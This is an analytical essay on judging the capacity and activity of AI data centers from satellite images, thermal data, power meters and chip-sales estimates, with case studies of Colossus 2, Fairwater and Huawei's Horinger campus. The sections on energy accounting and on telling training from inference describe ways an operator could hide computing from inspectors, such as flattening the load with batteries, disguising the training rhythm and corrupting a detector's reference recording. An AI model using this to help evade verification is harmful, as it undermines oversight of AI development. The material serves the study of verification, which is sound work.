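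Comparing the heat removed per fan shows how the error arose. If all 172 fans serve the first building, each removes somewhat more than 2 MW of heat. The model's estimate for each of the slightly smaller tower fans at Omaha is about 15 MW.

Building size is a useful check here because it doesn't depend on the type of cooling. Microsoft's *Inside the world’s most powerful AI datacenter* (2025) reports that the campus has three buildings with a combined floor area of 1.2 million square feet. If they are equal in size, 1.5 GW in one of them would mean about 40 kilowatts per square meter, four times the density that the later estimate implies. This check catches only gross errors, because an estimate of 600 MW would also have been wrong but would have looked much less strange.

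Fairwater's capacity remained difficult to estimate. Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected around a gigawatt for each building but warned that this figure was more speculative than its others. The later estimate puts the first building's total facility power at 440 to 520 MW, depending on the peak PUE. The regional grid operator, MISO, had planned for 1,480 MW of Microsoft load in the area in 2026, which Epoch AI concedes doesn't fully fit its own figures. A utility may plan for more power than a customer ends up using, so the planned load is better treated as an upper limit.

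Epoch AI no longer lists the cooling model among its methods for the Wisconsin campus. It does list the model for the sister campus in Georgia, where its *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* gives 636 MW for four buildings, but it also had drone pictures of that campus. Such pictures help identify the exact type of cooling equipment, but a state watching a rival will rarely have them.

The model doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings, such as those at New Carlisle, because they have no obvious fans to count. A single building can still house tens of thousands of Trainium chips. To estimate the capacity of these buildings, analysts have to rely on substations, permits and company statements.

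In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that chip numbers, chip types and power consumption are all hard to determine from satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists, which reports their argument, replies that images are still valuable for broad estimates of capacity. The record since then favors that reply for power capacity, provided that the observer identifies the cooling equipment correctly, but the doubts about chip types and actual consumption remain.

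### The dispute over Colossus 2

Companies have an incentive to announce large power capacities. According to The Information, people in the industry joke about "bragawatts" because companies announce far more gigawatts than they have in operation. Colossus 2, the xAI campus in Memphis, became the best public test of whether outsiders can detect an inflated capacity claim.

On January 17, 2026, xAI's founder, Elon Musk, posted that Colossus 2 was operational, called it the world's first gigawatt training cluster, and promised an upgrade to 1.5 GW in April. Two days later, Epoch AI replied that the site was running but probably wouldn't reach 1 GW until May. It added that the site lacked the cooling to run 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs at full power, even in winter, when cold air makes cooling easier. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported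 the exchange and put the site's cooling capacity at 350 MW.

Even a very large error in the cooling model couldn't explain a gap this wide. If the true capacity were double the estimate, it would be 700 MW. On the most generous reading of his claim, Musk meant total facility power, which at a peak PUE of 1.4 would imply 714 MW of IT power and at least as much cooling. The 550,000 GPUs would have needed about 1.2 GW of IT power, based on the figures disclosed for the site's first chips. The images ruled out that xAI could run all of those GPUs at full power, but not that it had them in the building.

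SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* counted 119 air-cooled chillers at the site on August 22, 2025, and estimated that they provided about 200 MW of cooling, enough for around 110,000 GB200s. Epoch AI counted 121 chillers in an image from September 8 and reached the same estimate of cooling capacity.

SpaceX, which has since absorbed xAI, later published figures that support this. Its S-1, the filing an American company makes before first selling shares to the public, describes a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200s using about 210 MW. Investors can sue over false statements in an S-1, so it deserves more trust than a social media post. Epoch AI takes the 210 MW as the power of the servers alone, which implies 239 MW of IT power in total. The estimate from the chiller count was within about 16 percent of that total, and the error may be smaller, since xAI could have added chillers before the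 cluster started in October.

The next table follows the site's growth in Epoch AI's estimates. The last column assumes a peak PUE of 1.4.

| Date | Equipment | IT power (MW) | Total facility power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 19, 2025 | Batteries and gas turbines apparently ready | 239 | 335 |
| January 13, 2026 | First array of air-cooled condensers almost complete | 239 | 335 |
| April 6, 2026 | First array running, second about half complete | 490 | 686 |
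| June 15, 2026 | Cooling for about 850 MW of IT power | 946 | 1,324 |
| February 25, 2027 (forecast) | Third building complete | 1,531 | 2,143 |

Colossus 2 thus passed 1 GW of total facility power between early April and mid-June, three to five months after Musk's post and consistent with Epoch AI's forecast of May. The site did not reach the promised 1.5 GW in April by any definition. In August, Epoch AI expected it to reach 1.5 GW of IT power in February 2027.

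Turbines are harder to count than chillers at Colossus 2. The turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, serve more than one xAI data center. Groups that sued xAI in April 2026 believed there were 33, and the state regulator later confirmed 46 temporary ones. Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. The counts come from different dates and may cover different types of turbine, so they could differ without anyone misreporting. But an analyst who relied on the lawsuit's count would have missed a good part of the power supply.

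The 946 MW figure for June also relies partly on information from the company. Epoch AI started from the expansion that SpaceX had described in its S-1, then checked whether the visible equipment could support it. The cooling was enough for about 850 MW of IT power and the power supply for about 900 MW, which Epoch AI accepted as confirmation. Both are within 10 percent of the company's figure, a gap too small to interpret with this method. If SpaceX had installed a tenth fewer chips than it planned, the images would have looked the same.

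## Telling whether a data center is running

A finished building may not be running yet, and its outdoor equipment shows only how much power it could use. At one point in 2026, Epoch AI credited the Abilene campus with 421 MW of IT power, about four buildings' worth, while crews were still fitting out the other four.

Even busy sites draw less power than their equipment's ratings suggest. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study in which H100 servers peaked at 8.4 kilowatts while training models, 18 percent below the manufacturer's 10.2-kilowatt rating. An observer who relies on the ratings could mistake a fully loaded hall for a partly idle one.

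### Moving fans, vapor, cars and cranes

A turning fan is the strongest sign of operation in an ordinary optical image. Many high-resolution satellites record each color with a separate row of detectors. As the satellite moves, the rows pass over the same spot a fraction of a second apart, and software then combines the colors into one picture. Still objects line up, but the blades of a turning fan appear as colored ghosts because they were at a different angle when each color was recorded.

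If the satellite records the colors a tenth of a second apart and a fan turns twice a second, the blades move 72 degrees between one color and the next. On a fan with four blades, spaced 90 degrees apart, the blades appear in a different position in each color. On a fan with five blades, spaced 72 degrees apart, each blade moves exactly to where its neighbor was, so the fan looks still. Colored ghosts are therefore good evidence that a fan is turning, but a fan can turn without producing them. The fans also have to be many pixels wide, so the method works better for large cooling tower fans than for the small fans on chillers.

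Fans can turn when no chips are computing. Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville* notes colored ghosts on a few of one building's fans but puts the site's IT power at zero. Engineers run the cooling system during commissioning, often with electric heaters in place of servers, so a hall without chips can also give off heat. The number of turning fans doesn't measure the load either, because operators often save electricity by running many fans slowly instead of a few fast.

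White vapor above a cooling tower is nearly as good a sign, but it depends on the weather. It forms when the tower's warm, moist air meets cold air, so it is common in winter and may be invisible on a hot, dry day. Dry coolers never produce it. Comparing two buildings in the same image controls for the weather. In Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which covers a campus in Inner Mongolia, an image from March 5, 2026 showed vapor above one building but not above another, where a crane was still standing. Epoch AI counted only the first as running at full capacity. By May 12, the other building had colored ghosts on its fans and cars parked in front, and Epoch AI counted it too.

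Cars and cranes are much weaker signs. The Federation of American Scientists points out that parked cars show only that staff are probably on site. The absence of cranes shows that the heavy lifting is over, which may be months before the first chips start running. Nor does construction equipment show that a site is idle. Colossus 1 in Memphis had been running for over a year when an October 2025 image still showed a lot filled with containers, probably for construction or storage.

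### Reading heat from orbit

Thermal satellites usually supply surface brightness temperature, a product listed in *SatVu*, part of UP42's catalog of satellite data. This is the temperature at which a perfect emitter would give off the radiation that the camera received. Bare metal emits thermal radiation poorly, so a hot metal duct can look cooler than the painted roof next to it. The camera also detects little of the warm air that carries most of the heat away. A thermal image can therefore show that a cooling unit is warmer than its neighbors, but converting that difference into megawatts would require knowing the airflow, the surface materials and the weather.

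Whether a satellite can detect the temperature difference depends largely on its resolution. The free Landsat satellites have thermal pixels about 100 meters across. A block of cooling equipment that covers 500 square meters and is 10 degrees Celsius warmer than its surroundings would fill 5 percent of a Landsat pixel and raise that pixel's temperature by about half a degree, less than the difference between a dry field and a damp one. At 3.5 meters, the resolution of the commercial satellite HotSat-2, the same block would cover about 40 pixels, each showing the full 10 degrees. A 5.5-meter tower fan is less than two pixels wide at that resolution, so the image can separate banks of towers but not reliably individual fans.

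HotSat-2 belongs to the British company SatVu. It launched on March 30, 2026 and began commercial operations in June, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026). Several conditions affect what it can show:

- **Time of day.** The camera records mid-wave infrared, at wavelengths of about 3.7 to 5 micrometers, where reflected sunlight adds to the radiation that surfaces emit. Sunlight also heats roofs and asphalt. Night images are easier to interpret.
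- **Season.** Warm equipment stands out most against cold ground.
- **Wind.** Moving air cools exposed surfaces and reduces the contrast. A windy night can make a busy site look half idle.
- **Cooling type.** A dry cooler gives off its heat as hot air from warm metal coils. An evaporative tower carries away much of its heat in water vapor, so its surfaces can stay cooler for the same load. Two sites with equal power can look quite different.

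Satellites may not detect heat that a data center releases into deep water. They have tracked warm water from a 5,900 MW nuclear plant in South Korea for up to 100 km, but the plant discharges it at the surface. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a smaller, deeper discharge would leave no comparable trace.

No independent, peer-reviewed study seems to have tested satellite thermal images on AI data centers, and the Federation of American Scientists still lists the subject as future research. The nearest published evidence concerns much weaker heat sources. *The use of spectral indices in environmental monitoring of smouldering coal-waste dumps* (2026) examined a dump in Chorzów, Poland, in satellite images at 30 meters. The warm area appeared as clusters of two to five pixels, about 1 degree warmer than their surroundings. It had been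 visible since 1999 and was clearest in January and February, so even coarse images can reveal a persistent heat source. But an analyst can compare many winters of images of a fire that smolders for decades, and would have only a few images to judge whether a rival's new data hall started last week.

SatVu itself claims much more. In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, it promises investors proof that a site has started running, often days or weeks before any announcement. It also promises monitoring in any weather, but no infrared camera can image the ground through cloud. SatVu published the piece in January 2026, when it had no working satellite. Its example was an image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, that its first satellite, HotSat-1, took before the satellite's camera failed, as Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reported. ESA dates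 the failure to December 2023.

SatVu says active chillers and transformers stand out from dormant ones in the Rockdale image, and *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* repeats the claim. This is plausible, but only a comparison with the mine's power records could show how often such readings are right. SatVu has since reported at least one success with HotSat-2. According to its *Hot or Not* (2026), the firm AllSource Analysis used HotSat-2 images and other data to conclude that part of a Texas gas-export terminal was running in August. However, a terminal with burning flares is a much easier target than a data center.

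Abilene would be a good place for a proper test, because Oracle has announced how many buildings are running and when. UP42's catalog already shows a HotSat-2 image of a data center there. An analyst could classify each building as running or not from such images, without knowing the dates, and then count the errors.

Drones have a stronger record because they fly low and can return at a chosen hour. SynMax's *Vulcan Weekly Research* declared Abilene's first two units operational based on thermal drone flights. SynMax says satellite images can't confirm that a unit is running, but it sells the drone surveys, so its view of satellites deserves the same caution as SatVu's.

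### Following the electricity

In 2024 the main proposals for this kind of monitoring were still largely untested. Wasil, Reed and colleagues examined ten ways to detect unauthorized data centers or training runs in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). They considered infrared images particularly promising for finding hidden sites, because the heat from computing is hard to mask. They also proposed monitoring energy use, with either grid data obtained through espionage or devices that measure grid activity.

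In practice, most energy monitoring needs someone on the ground or inside a network, though Wasil and colleagues class it, like satellites, as national technical means.

| Evidence | How an observer can get it | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid meter data | Agreed access or espionage | The site's draw from the grid over time | Misses electricity generated on site |
| Sensors on or near power lines | Agreed access or a covert visit | Changes in current, within seconds if the sensor is fast | Someone has to place and protect the sensor |
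| Fuel deliveries | Satellites for trucks; company data or espionage for pipelines | Average fuel use over weeks | Storage tanks hide the timing, and pipeline gas leaves nothing to photograph |
| Turbine exhaust | Thermal camera on a drone or plane, perhaps on a satellite | Which turbines are hot | Doesn't give each turbine's output |

Satellites that measure nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant from burning fuel, can provide some additional evidence at very large or isolated power plants. But their pixels are several kilometers wide, so the exhaust of a data center near a city blends with pollution from other sources.

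When a data center generates its own power, the grid operator's meter may record nothing, but the heat from generation makes its activity easier to detect with thermal monitoring. A gas turbine that converts 35 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity gives off about 186 MW of heat for every 100 MW it generates. Most of that heat leaves in exhaust at several hundred degrees, so the turbine is among the hottest equipment in the area. An operator could disguise this heat as a power plant's ordinary exhaust by putting the data center inside the plant, an evasion that Wasil and colleagues mention.

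Wasil and colleagues also suggested converting a site's total energy into an approximate number of computing operations, though they warned that this might catch only large violations. Later measurements bear out the warning. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much extra computing an operator could hide behind an honest-looking power bill, even if the inspector's meter were perfect. The energy that the meter records has three parts:

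- Total energy = declared operations × energy per declared operation + hidden operations × energy per hidden operation + overhead energy

The inspector sees only the total, and the energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. This leaves room to cheat:

- Most that can be hidden = (range of energy per declared operation × declared operations + range of overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

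Suppose an operator declares 100 units of work, each of which could legitimately take between 1 and 1.5 joules. The inspector has to accept a total as high as 150 joules. If the operator runs the declared work at 1 joule per unit, it uses only 100 joules, and the other 50 can power 50 hidden units at 1 joule each, provided the machine has time to run them.

Kimpson and colleagues calculate that an operator using Nvidia A100 chips could, in the worst case, hide work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. This bound assumes that every factor is as favorable to the cheater as possible at once, which may be impossible in practice, but a schedule they tested hid at least 0.41 times the declared capacity. The bound fell to 0.059 only when the inspector had much more information,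 including the ability to rerun the declared work under the same conditions. Energy totals can therefore show that a large site is busy, but inspectors can't use them to enforce a tight limit on computing if the operator is trying to cheat.

### The gas turbines in Memphis

Colossus 1, xAI's first Memphis site, is the best public example of using images to check how a data center gets its power. The Federation of American Scientists writes that xAI was offered permits in 2024 for 15 temporary gas turbines. Aerial photos taken on March 31, 2025, for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, showed 35 turbines.

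The Federation calls this a clear violation. The pictures alone couldn't prove one, because county officials had maintained that temporary turbines needed no permit for their first 364 days. The pictures also couldn't show how many turbines were burning gas, and local officials had said that only 15 were in use. The Law Center then released aerial thermal images and reported that 33 of the 35 turbines were giving off substantial heat. A turbine stays warm for some time after it stops, so a single thermal image can overstate the number running. But heat from 33 turbines is hard to reconcile with 20 of the 35 being in storage.

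After public complaints, xAI began removing turbines. In July 2025 it received approval for 15 permanent ones, and the Federation counted 12 in a satellite image from October 19. The count supports the Federation's conclusion that xAI was keeping to the permitted number, but it can't show how long each turbine ran or how much it polluted.

The grid was taking over the load as the turbines were removed, so their removal did not mean the site was computing less. In May 2025 the Memphis utility said it was supplying 150 MW and expected to supply another 150 MW that fall, and the October image shows the substation for the second supply. Hot turbines alone would have suggested a steep decline in activity, so turbine images need to be read together with evidence about the grid connection.

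A rival state could repeat only part of the Memphis campaigners' work. Satellites can count turbines, and HotSat-2 could probably detect their hot exhaust, since a trailer-sized turbine is several pixels long. But a rival state would lack the access available in Memphis, where campaigners could fly a plane over the site, a public utility explained the power supply, and residents could complain to a regulator.

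### Telling training from inference

Training and inference draw power in different patterns. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute at the same time, then pause to exchange results, and repeat this cycle about once a second. Power drops by roughly 30 percent during each exchange, so a run that peaks at 100 MW swings by about 30 MW. In inference, requests arrive and finish at different times, so the combined load has no regular cycle.

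Hourly data don't show this rhythm, so training looks like a large, steady industrial load, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), although power can fall to 20 or 25 percent within seconds when many chips go idle. A steady load suggests training, and so does running close to the power limit. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* cites a study in which training left about 3 percent of the available power unused at its peaks, while inference left about 21 percent. A remote observer can hardly use that difference, because estimates of a site's capacity are often off by more than 20 percent.

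Mixed use makes slow data even less informative. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) modeled a shared pool of GPUs in which inference had priority and batch training jobs used whatever was left. This smoothed total demand but preserved the rapid changes, so an observer would have to look for training in those changes.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a single meter for a whole facility could pick out the rhythm. Real training doesn't keep perfect time, because an overheated chip or a congested network can slow every cycle, so their method follows a beat that drifts:

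1. Cut a five-minute power recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. In each frame, measure how strongly power fluctuates at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, compared with the median for that frame.
3. Find the path through the frames that follows the strongest fluctuations, subtracting a penalty each time it shifts to another frequency.
4. Report training if the path's average score is higher than inference would produce 99 percent of the time.

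The method detected at least 96 percent of training runs when the operator made no attempt to hide them. The detection rate of a simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency fell from 98 percent to 23 percent when the beat drifted moderately.

The meter has to take at least two readings per second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading per second, detection fell to 33 percent. Averaging over a full second lowered detection just as much, because it blends the high and low halves of a one-second cycle. If the meter filters out fast signals before sampling, as many do, it needs about 3.4 readings per second.

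Satellites cannot meet these requirements. A thermal image shows a single moment, HotSat-1 could return to a site only every one or two days, and the water in a cooling system evens out changes that last a second. An observer needs a fast meter on the site's power supply, which requires agreed access or a successful covert operation.

Operators can try to disguise the rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight ways to do this. When training was mixed with other work and made up only 20 percent of the load, their method still detected every run. The most effective disguise was to vary the amount of work in each cycle drastically. This hid training in 73 percent of five-minute recordings, but the method detected 87 percent of such runs within a full day of monitoring, with a false alarm rate of about 0.1 percent. In small experiments, this disguise also required 93 percent more computing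 to train an equally good model, though nobody knows whether the increase would be as large for a frontier model.

Batteries are a more serious problem. A battery that discharges while the chips compute and recharges while they exchange data could make the site's load look flat without slowing training. An operator could have an innocent reason to install one, since grid operators also want smoother loads. An inspector could still see the rhythm by putting a meter on the battery or between the battery and the chips. That requires access deeper inside the site, so a spy with a sensor on the outside line couldn't do the same.

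False alarms are another difficulty. Bulk inference jobs and a chip's own power controls can also produce regular cycles, and the meter would pick up small training jobs that an agreement allows. The most serious limitation is that the results come from simulated power data. The training model draws on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference model themselves and haven't checked it against a real facility. The 96 percent figure is best taken as a reason to run a field trial.

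Evidence from real hardware comes from sensors much closer to the chips. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) used a current probe on a single GPU's power supply to distinguish training from other work with 97 percent accuracy, though some ways of disguising the work reduced this considerably. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues include such sensors among six possible layers of verification, but they consider the technology unfinished and treat satellite images as only a supplement.

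Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded one Nvidia H200 doing only permitted work and used a detector to flag anything that looked different, rather than teaching it what training looks like. The detector found all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

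The detector's weak point was the reference recording. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold made the detector miss one form of hidden training, without causing any false alarms that might reveal the problem. An inspector would therefore need to control what the GPU runs during the reference recording, which requires considerably more access than clamping a probe to a cable.

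## From megawatts to chips, computing power and use

An analyst can't tell how much computing a site can do from its IT power alone, because some chips compute several times as much per watt as others. The analyst also has to work out which chips are inside and how many of the racks are full. Epoch AI's study of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia shows the whole calculation, from rooftop cooling towers to an estimate of how many chips the site holds.

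### From cooling towers to chips at Horinger

Huawei is China's biggest developer of AI chips, which it sells under the name Ascend. In October 2023, crews began clearing three zones at its data center campus in Hohhot's Horinger New Area. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the campus's computing capacity from satellite images, public documents and estimates of Huawei's chip sales.

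The West, South and North zones contain nearly identical three-story buildings, but the cooling equipment on their roofs differs. In an image from August 18, 2026, two buildings in the South zone had many cooling towers and chillers. One building in the North zone had three towers and several small chillers, and its neighbor had no cooling equipment that Cottier and Bye could make out. Modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average, so Cottier and Bye judged that the North zone, with so little cooling, was unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and left it out. The cooling equipment hadn't changed for at least six months, which makes it less likely that more towers were still to be installed there.

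That left four buildings that looked complete, two in the South zone and two in the West. The cooling model put their combined IT power at 286 MW.

To account for empty racks, Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by 76 percent, the reported rack occupancy for the Horinger New Area. This lowers the total to about 216 MW. The table divides the 216 MW among the buildings, using the running totals in Epoch AI's record of the campus.

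| Building | Zone | Start of operation | IT power (MW) | Computing capacity (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | West | June 11, 2025 | 42 | 19,000 |
| 4 | South | May 12, 2026 | 45 | 22,000 |
| 5 | South | August 18, 2026 | 83 | 40,000 |
| 2 | West | December 22, 2026 (forecast) | 46 | 23,000 |

Epoch AI counts the first three buildings, which total 170 MW, as running, mainly because some of their cooling fans were turning. Building 2 had shown no such sign. A local government announcement indicated that it passed its completion paperwork around September 23, and Epoch AI allows three more months to install the servers.

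No public document lists the chips in these buildings, so Cottier and Bye inferred them from what Huawei was selling at the time:

1. Take the date when a building started running, such as June 2025 for Building 1.
2. Go back four months, the assumed lag between the sale of a chip and its use. For Building 1, that gives February 2025.
3. Assume that the racks hold whatever Huawei was selling then. For Building 1, this is mostly the Ascend 910C with some of the older 910B. For the other buildings, it is only the 910C.
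4. Divide the building's IT power by the power that each chip needs, including its share of the server and network equipment.

The three running buildings hold an estimated 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B chips, at 1.5 kilowatts of IT power per chip. Huawei's disclosures suggest that a 910C performs at around 0.76 H100e. The 910Cs provide about 80,000 H100e, and the campus total is 81,000, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

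Cottier and Bye checked this against Huawei's total sales, which they estimate at 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Horinger would have taken 11 to 12 percent of them, which is plausible for one of Huawei's main sites. The check rules out an absurdly high estimate, but it can't show that the chips went to Horinger rather than another customer.

In November, Horinger's estimated 81,000 H100e was about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, which Epoch AI then put at 1,112,000 H100e. Given the confidence interval for Horinger, the share could be anywhere from 3 to 13 percent. Epoch AI has since raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,475,000 H100e, which reduces Horinger's share to between 5 and 6 percent. It is therefore much more certain that Horinger is far behind than how many chips it has. Its rank within China is less certain. Cottier and Bye searched the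 country's major hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed it, VNET's campus at Ulanqab and another Huawei campus at Wuhu, but they could have missed others.

### Which assumption matters most

One way to compare the assumptions is to change them one at a time and recalculate the 81,000 H100e.

| Assumption | Change | Result (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| IT power, from the cooling equipment | 1.4 times lower or higher | 58,000 or 113,000 |
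| Rack occupancy of 76 percent | Half full or completely full | 53,000 or 107,000 |
| Building 5 is running | Not running yet | 41,000 |
| Chips are Huawei's | Nvidia chips, as efficient as those at Colossus 2 | About 200,000 |

If the chips are Huawei's, the power estimate probably adds the most uncertainty. Epoch AI's usual margin is a factor of 1.4 at 80 percent confidence. At 90 percent confidence, the margin grows to about 1.54, assuming a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which gives a range of 53,000 to 125,000 H100e. The top of this range is fairly close to the top of Cottier and Bye's interval, but the bottom is well above theirs. Something else must explain the low end of their interval, and the most likely explanation is that the buildings hold fewer chips than they have room for.

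The margin of 1.4 may also be too narrow for this campus. It applies to all of Epoch AI's sites, and at many of them a permit or company statement corrects the cooling model's estimate. At Horinger the cooling model was the main method, and product specifications suggest that it can be off by a factor of two.

The occupancy figure is also weak evidence. It is an average for the whole New Area, and halls full of scarce AI chips could be fuller or emptier than that. It also measures the share of racks in use, which can differ from the share of power in use because one rack may draw far more power than another.

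Building 5 accounts for nearly half of the running capacity. Epoch AI counted it as running because it looked complete and some of its fans were turning on August 18. Fans can also turn during commissioning, so in August a cautious analyst could have defended an estimate half as large as Epoch AI's. By December the building has probably filled up.

The four-month lag matters much less because it affects only the mix of chips in Building 1, which holds less than a quarter of the total.

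### Why equal megawatts can mean unequal computing capacity

An Nvidia B200 has the computing power of about 2.5 H100e, 3.3 times that of a Huawei 910C. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* similarly puts the 910C at a third of the performance of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, the generation that includes the B200. Nvidia's advantage per megawatt is somewhat smaller, at about 2.5 times, because each of its chips also uses more power.

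The next table compares Horinger with Colossus 2 and with a Google campus in Omaha, for which Epoch AI has also published a forecast.

| Site | IT power (MW) | Computing capacity (H100e) | H100e per 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger, three running buildings | 170 | 81,000 | 48,000 |
| Horinger, Building 6 (forecast for early 2028) | 135 | 37,000 | 27,000 |
| Google Omaha | 237 | 199,000 | 84,000 |
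| Google Omaha (forecast for the third quarter of 2028) | 395 | 904,000 | 229,000 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 118,000 |

At Omaha, Epoch AI expects power to grow by two-thirds and computing capacity to grow 4.5-fold, presumably because Google will install newer chips. At Horinger, it expects power to grow faster than computing capacity. Building 6 can reportedly hold 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, and Epoch AI assumes they will be 950DTs, which have about half the 8-bit performance of an H100. An analyst who assumed that newer chips always compute more per watt would overestimate Building 6's computing capacity.

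In a separate analysis of Huawei's plans, Epoch AI explains why the newer chip is weaker on this measure. The 910C has two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimeters each, and many of them reportedly came from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The 950 depends much more on a Chinese factory with less advanced equipment, so Huawei probably shrank the pieces to about 400 square millimeters to get more working chips from each wafer. The comparison also depends partly on the unit, because H100e here measures 8-bit performance and the 950DT is twice as fast with 4-bit numbers, which are suitable for some uses.

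Published specifications also overstate what Huawei's chips achieve in practice. In tests by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, the 910C delivered 60 percent of an H100's inference performance, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also gives 60 percent, but it cites the same researchers, so it isn't a second measurement. If each 910C counted as 0.60 of an H100 instead of 0.76, Horinger's total would fall to about 64,000 H100e. Epoch AI attributes much of the difference to immature software, so Huawei could narrow it without any change visible by satellite.

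Floor area is an even poorer guide to computing capacity than power is. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system spreads 384 chips over 16 racks, while Nvidia's standard system fits 72 GPUs into one. On the figures above, the 16 Huawei racks have about 290 H100e in total and the Nvidia rack about 180, so Nvidia's system has roughly ten times as much computing capacity per rack.

### What chip intelligence adds

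A campus that Huawei owns and equips very likely uses Ascend chips. It is much harder to guess which chips other Chinese companies use, because many want Nvidia's and some have obtained them despite American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 H100e would be about a third of China's total computing capacity. The low end is well supported, since indictments and investigative reports account for nearly 300,000. The higher figures depend on how much smuggling has gone undetected.

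Even legally imported chips differ widely in processing power. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that Nvidia's H200 has over six times the processing power of the H20, an earlier chip that the United States approved for China. A satellite image of a data hall wouldn't show which of the two chips it holds.

Production figures can also correct an estimate based on power alone. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, totaling 880,000 H100e, compared with 23 million H100e from Nvidia. At Horinger's 1.5 kilowatts per chip, those chips would use a little over 2 GW of IT power. If satellites found 5 GW of new AI halls in China in one year, Huawei's chips for that year could fill less than half of them. The rest would be empty or contain imported, smuggled or stockpiled chips, and an analyst would have to find out which.

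Epoch AI based its production estimate largely on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packed next to an AI chip's processor. China makes little of it so far. Memory factories and imports are therefore worth watching as closely as construction sites, though outside observers learn about them from trade records, informants and dismantled chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that governments should track AI chips instead of data centers. The argument is strong under a verification agreement, because a chip remains useful wherever its owner moves it. But a state without its rival's cooperation can't follow individual chips, so it needs evidence about both data centers and chip supply.

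### The skeptics' case and the reply

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz object that satellite images reveal too little about chip numbers, chip types and power consumption. Horinger is a fair test of this objection, and the images there showed none of the three directly. Cottier and Bye took the chip type from sales estimates, calculated the number of chips from cooling capacity and an occupancy rate, and estimated how much power the installed equipment could use rather than how much it was using.

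Colossus 1 is the best example supporting the Federation of American Scientists' reply that images still allow broad estimates of capacity. The Memphis utility had published a capacity of 150 MW for one substation there, and a later image showed another of about the same size. The Federation inferred that the new one could also supply about 150 MW, which matched the utility's announcement of an additional 150 MW. The Federation made the inference after that announcement, so this wasn't a blind test. It also noted that Epoch AI's estimates for the site, which ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, were in line with an expected 300 MW, though many other capacities would also have fit so wide a range.

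The two positions are closer than they sound. The Federation itself concludes that images are better suited to checking visible infrastructure than to measuring computing. Heim and Pilz were right that the chip count has to come from elsewhere. But at Horinger the images distinguished the AI halls from identical buildings next door and dated the start of each hall, which sales data could not have done. Sales data alone would have shown how many 910Cs Huawei had sold, without showing where any of them were.

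### Who uses the machines, and for what

Even a perfect count of the chips wouldn't show who is using them. AI companies rent computing capacity from cloud companies under contracts that are often secret, and Epoch AI writes that it sometimes doesn't know a site's users or how much of the site each one has. It lists Google DeepMind as the user of Google's Omaha campus but labels that entry speculative. Horinger probably serves many customers, and Huawei describes the servers there as suitable for both training and inference.

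*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), to which both Heim and Pilz contributed, likewise points out that finding a data center doesn't identify the AI models that run there. Identifying them would require reports from the owner, who would have to separate AI work from everything else and might have to reveal customers' private information. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington can't know how China uses its computing capacity without a scheme requiring sellers to identify their customers. That would help with Chinese companies that buy or rent from firms under American jurisdiction, but not with those that rent from Huawei.

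These unknowns can matter more than all the errors in the megawatts. The amount of computing in a training run is roughly:

- Operations = H100e × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ per second × share of the chips used × share of peak speed reached × seconds of training

If one company used all of Horinger's 81,000 H100e for 100 days at 40 percent of peak speed, the run would take about 5.5 × 10²⁶ operations. If the company rented only a quarter of the chips, the same 100 days would give 1.4 × 10²⁶. The two cases could look the same from outside the buildings if other customers kept the remaining chips busy.

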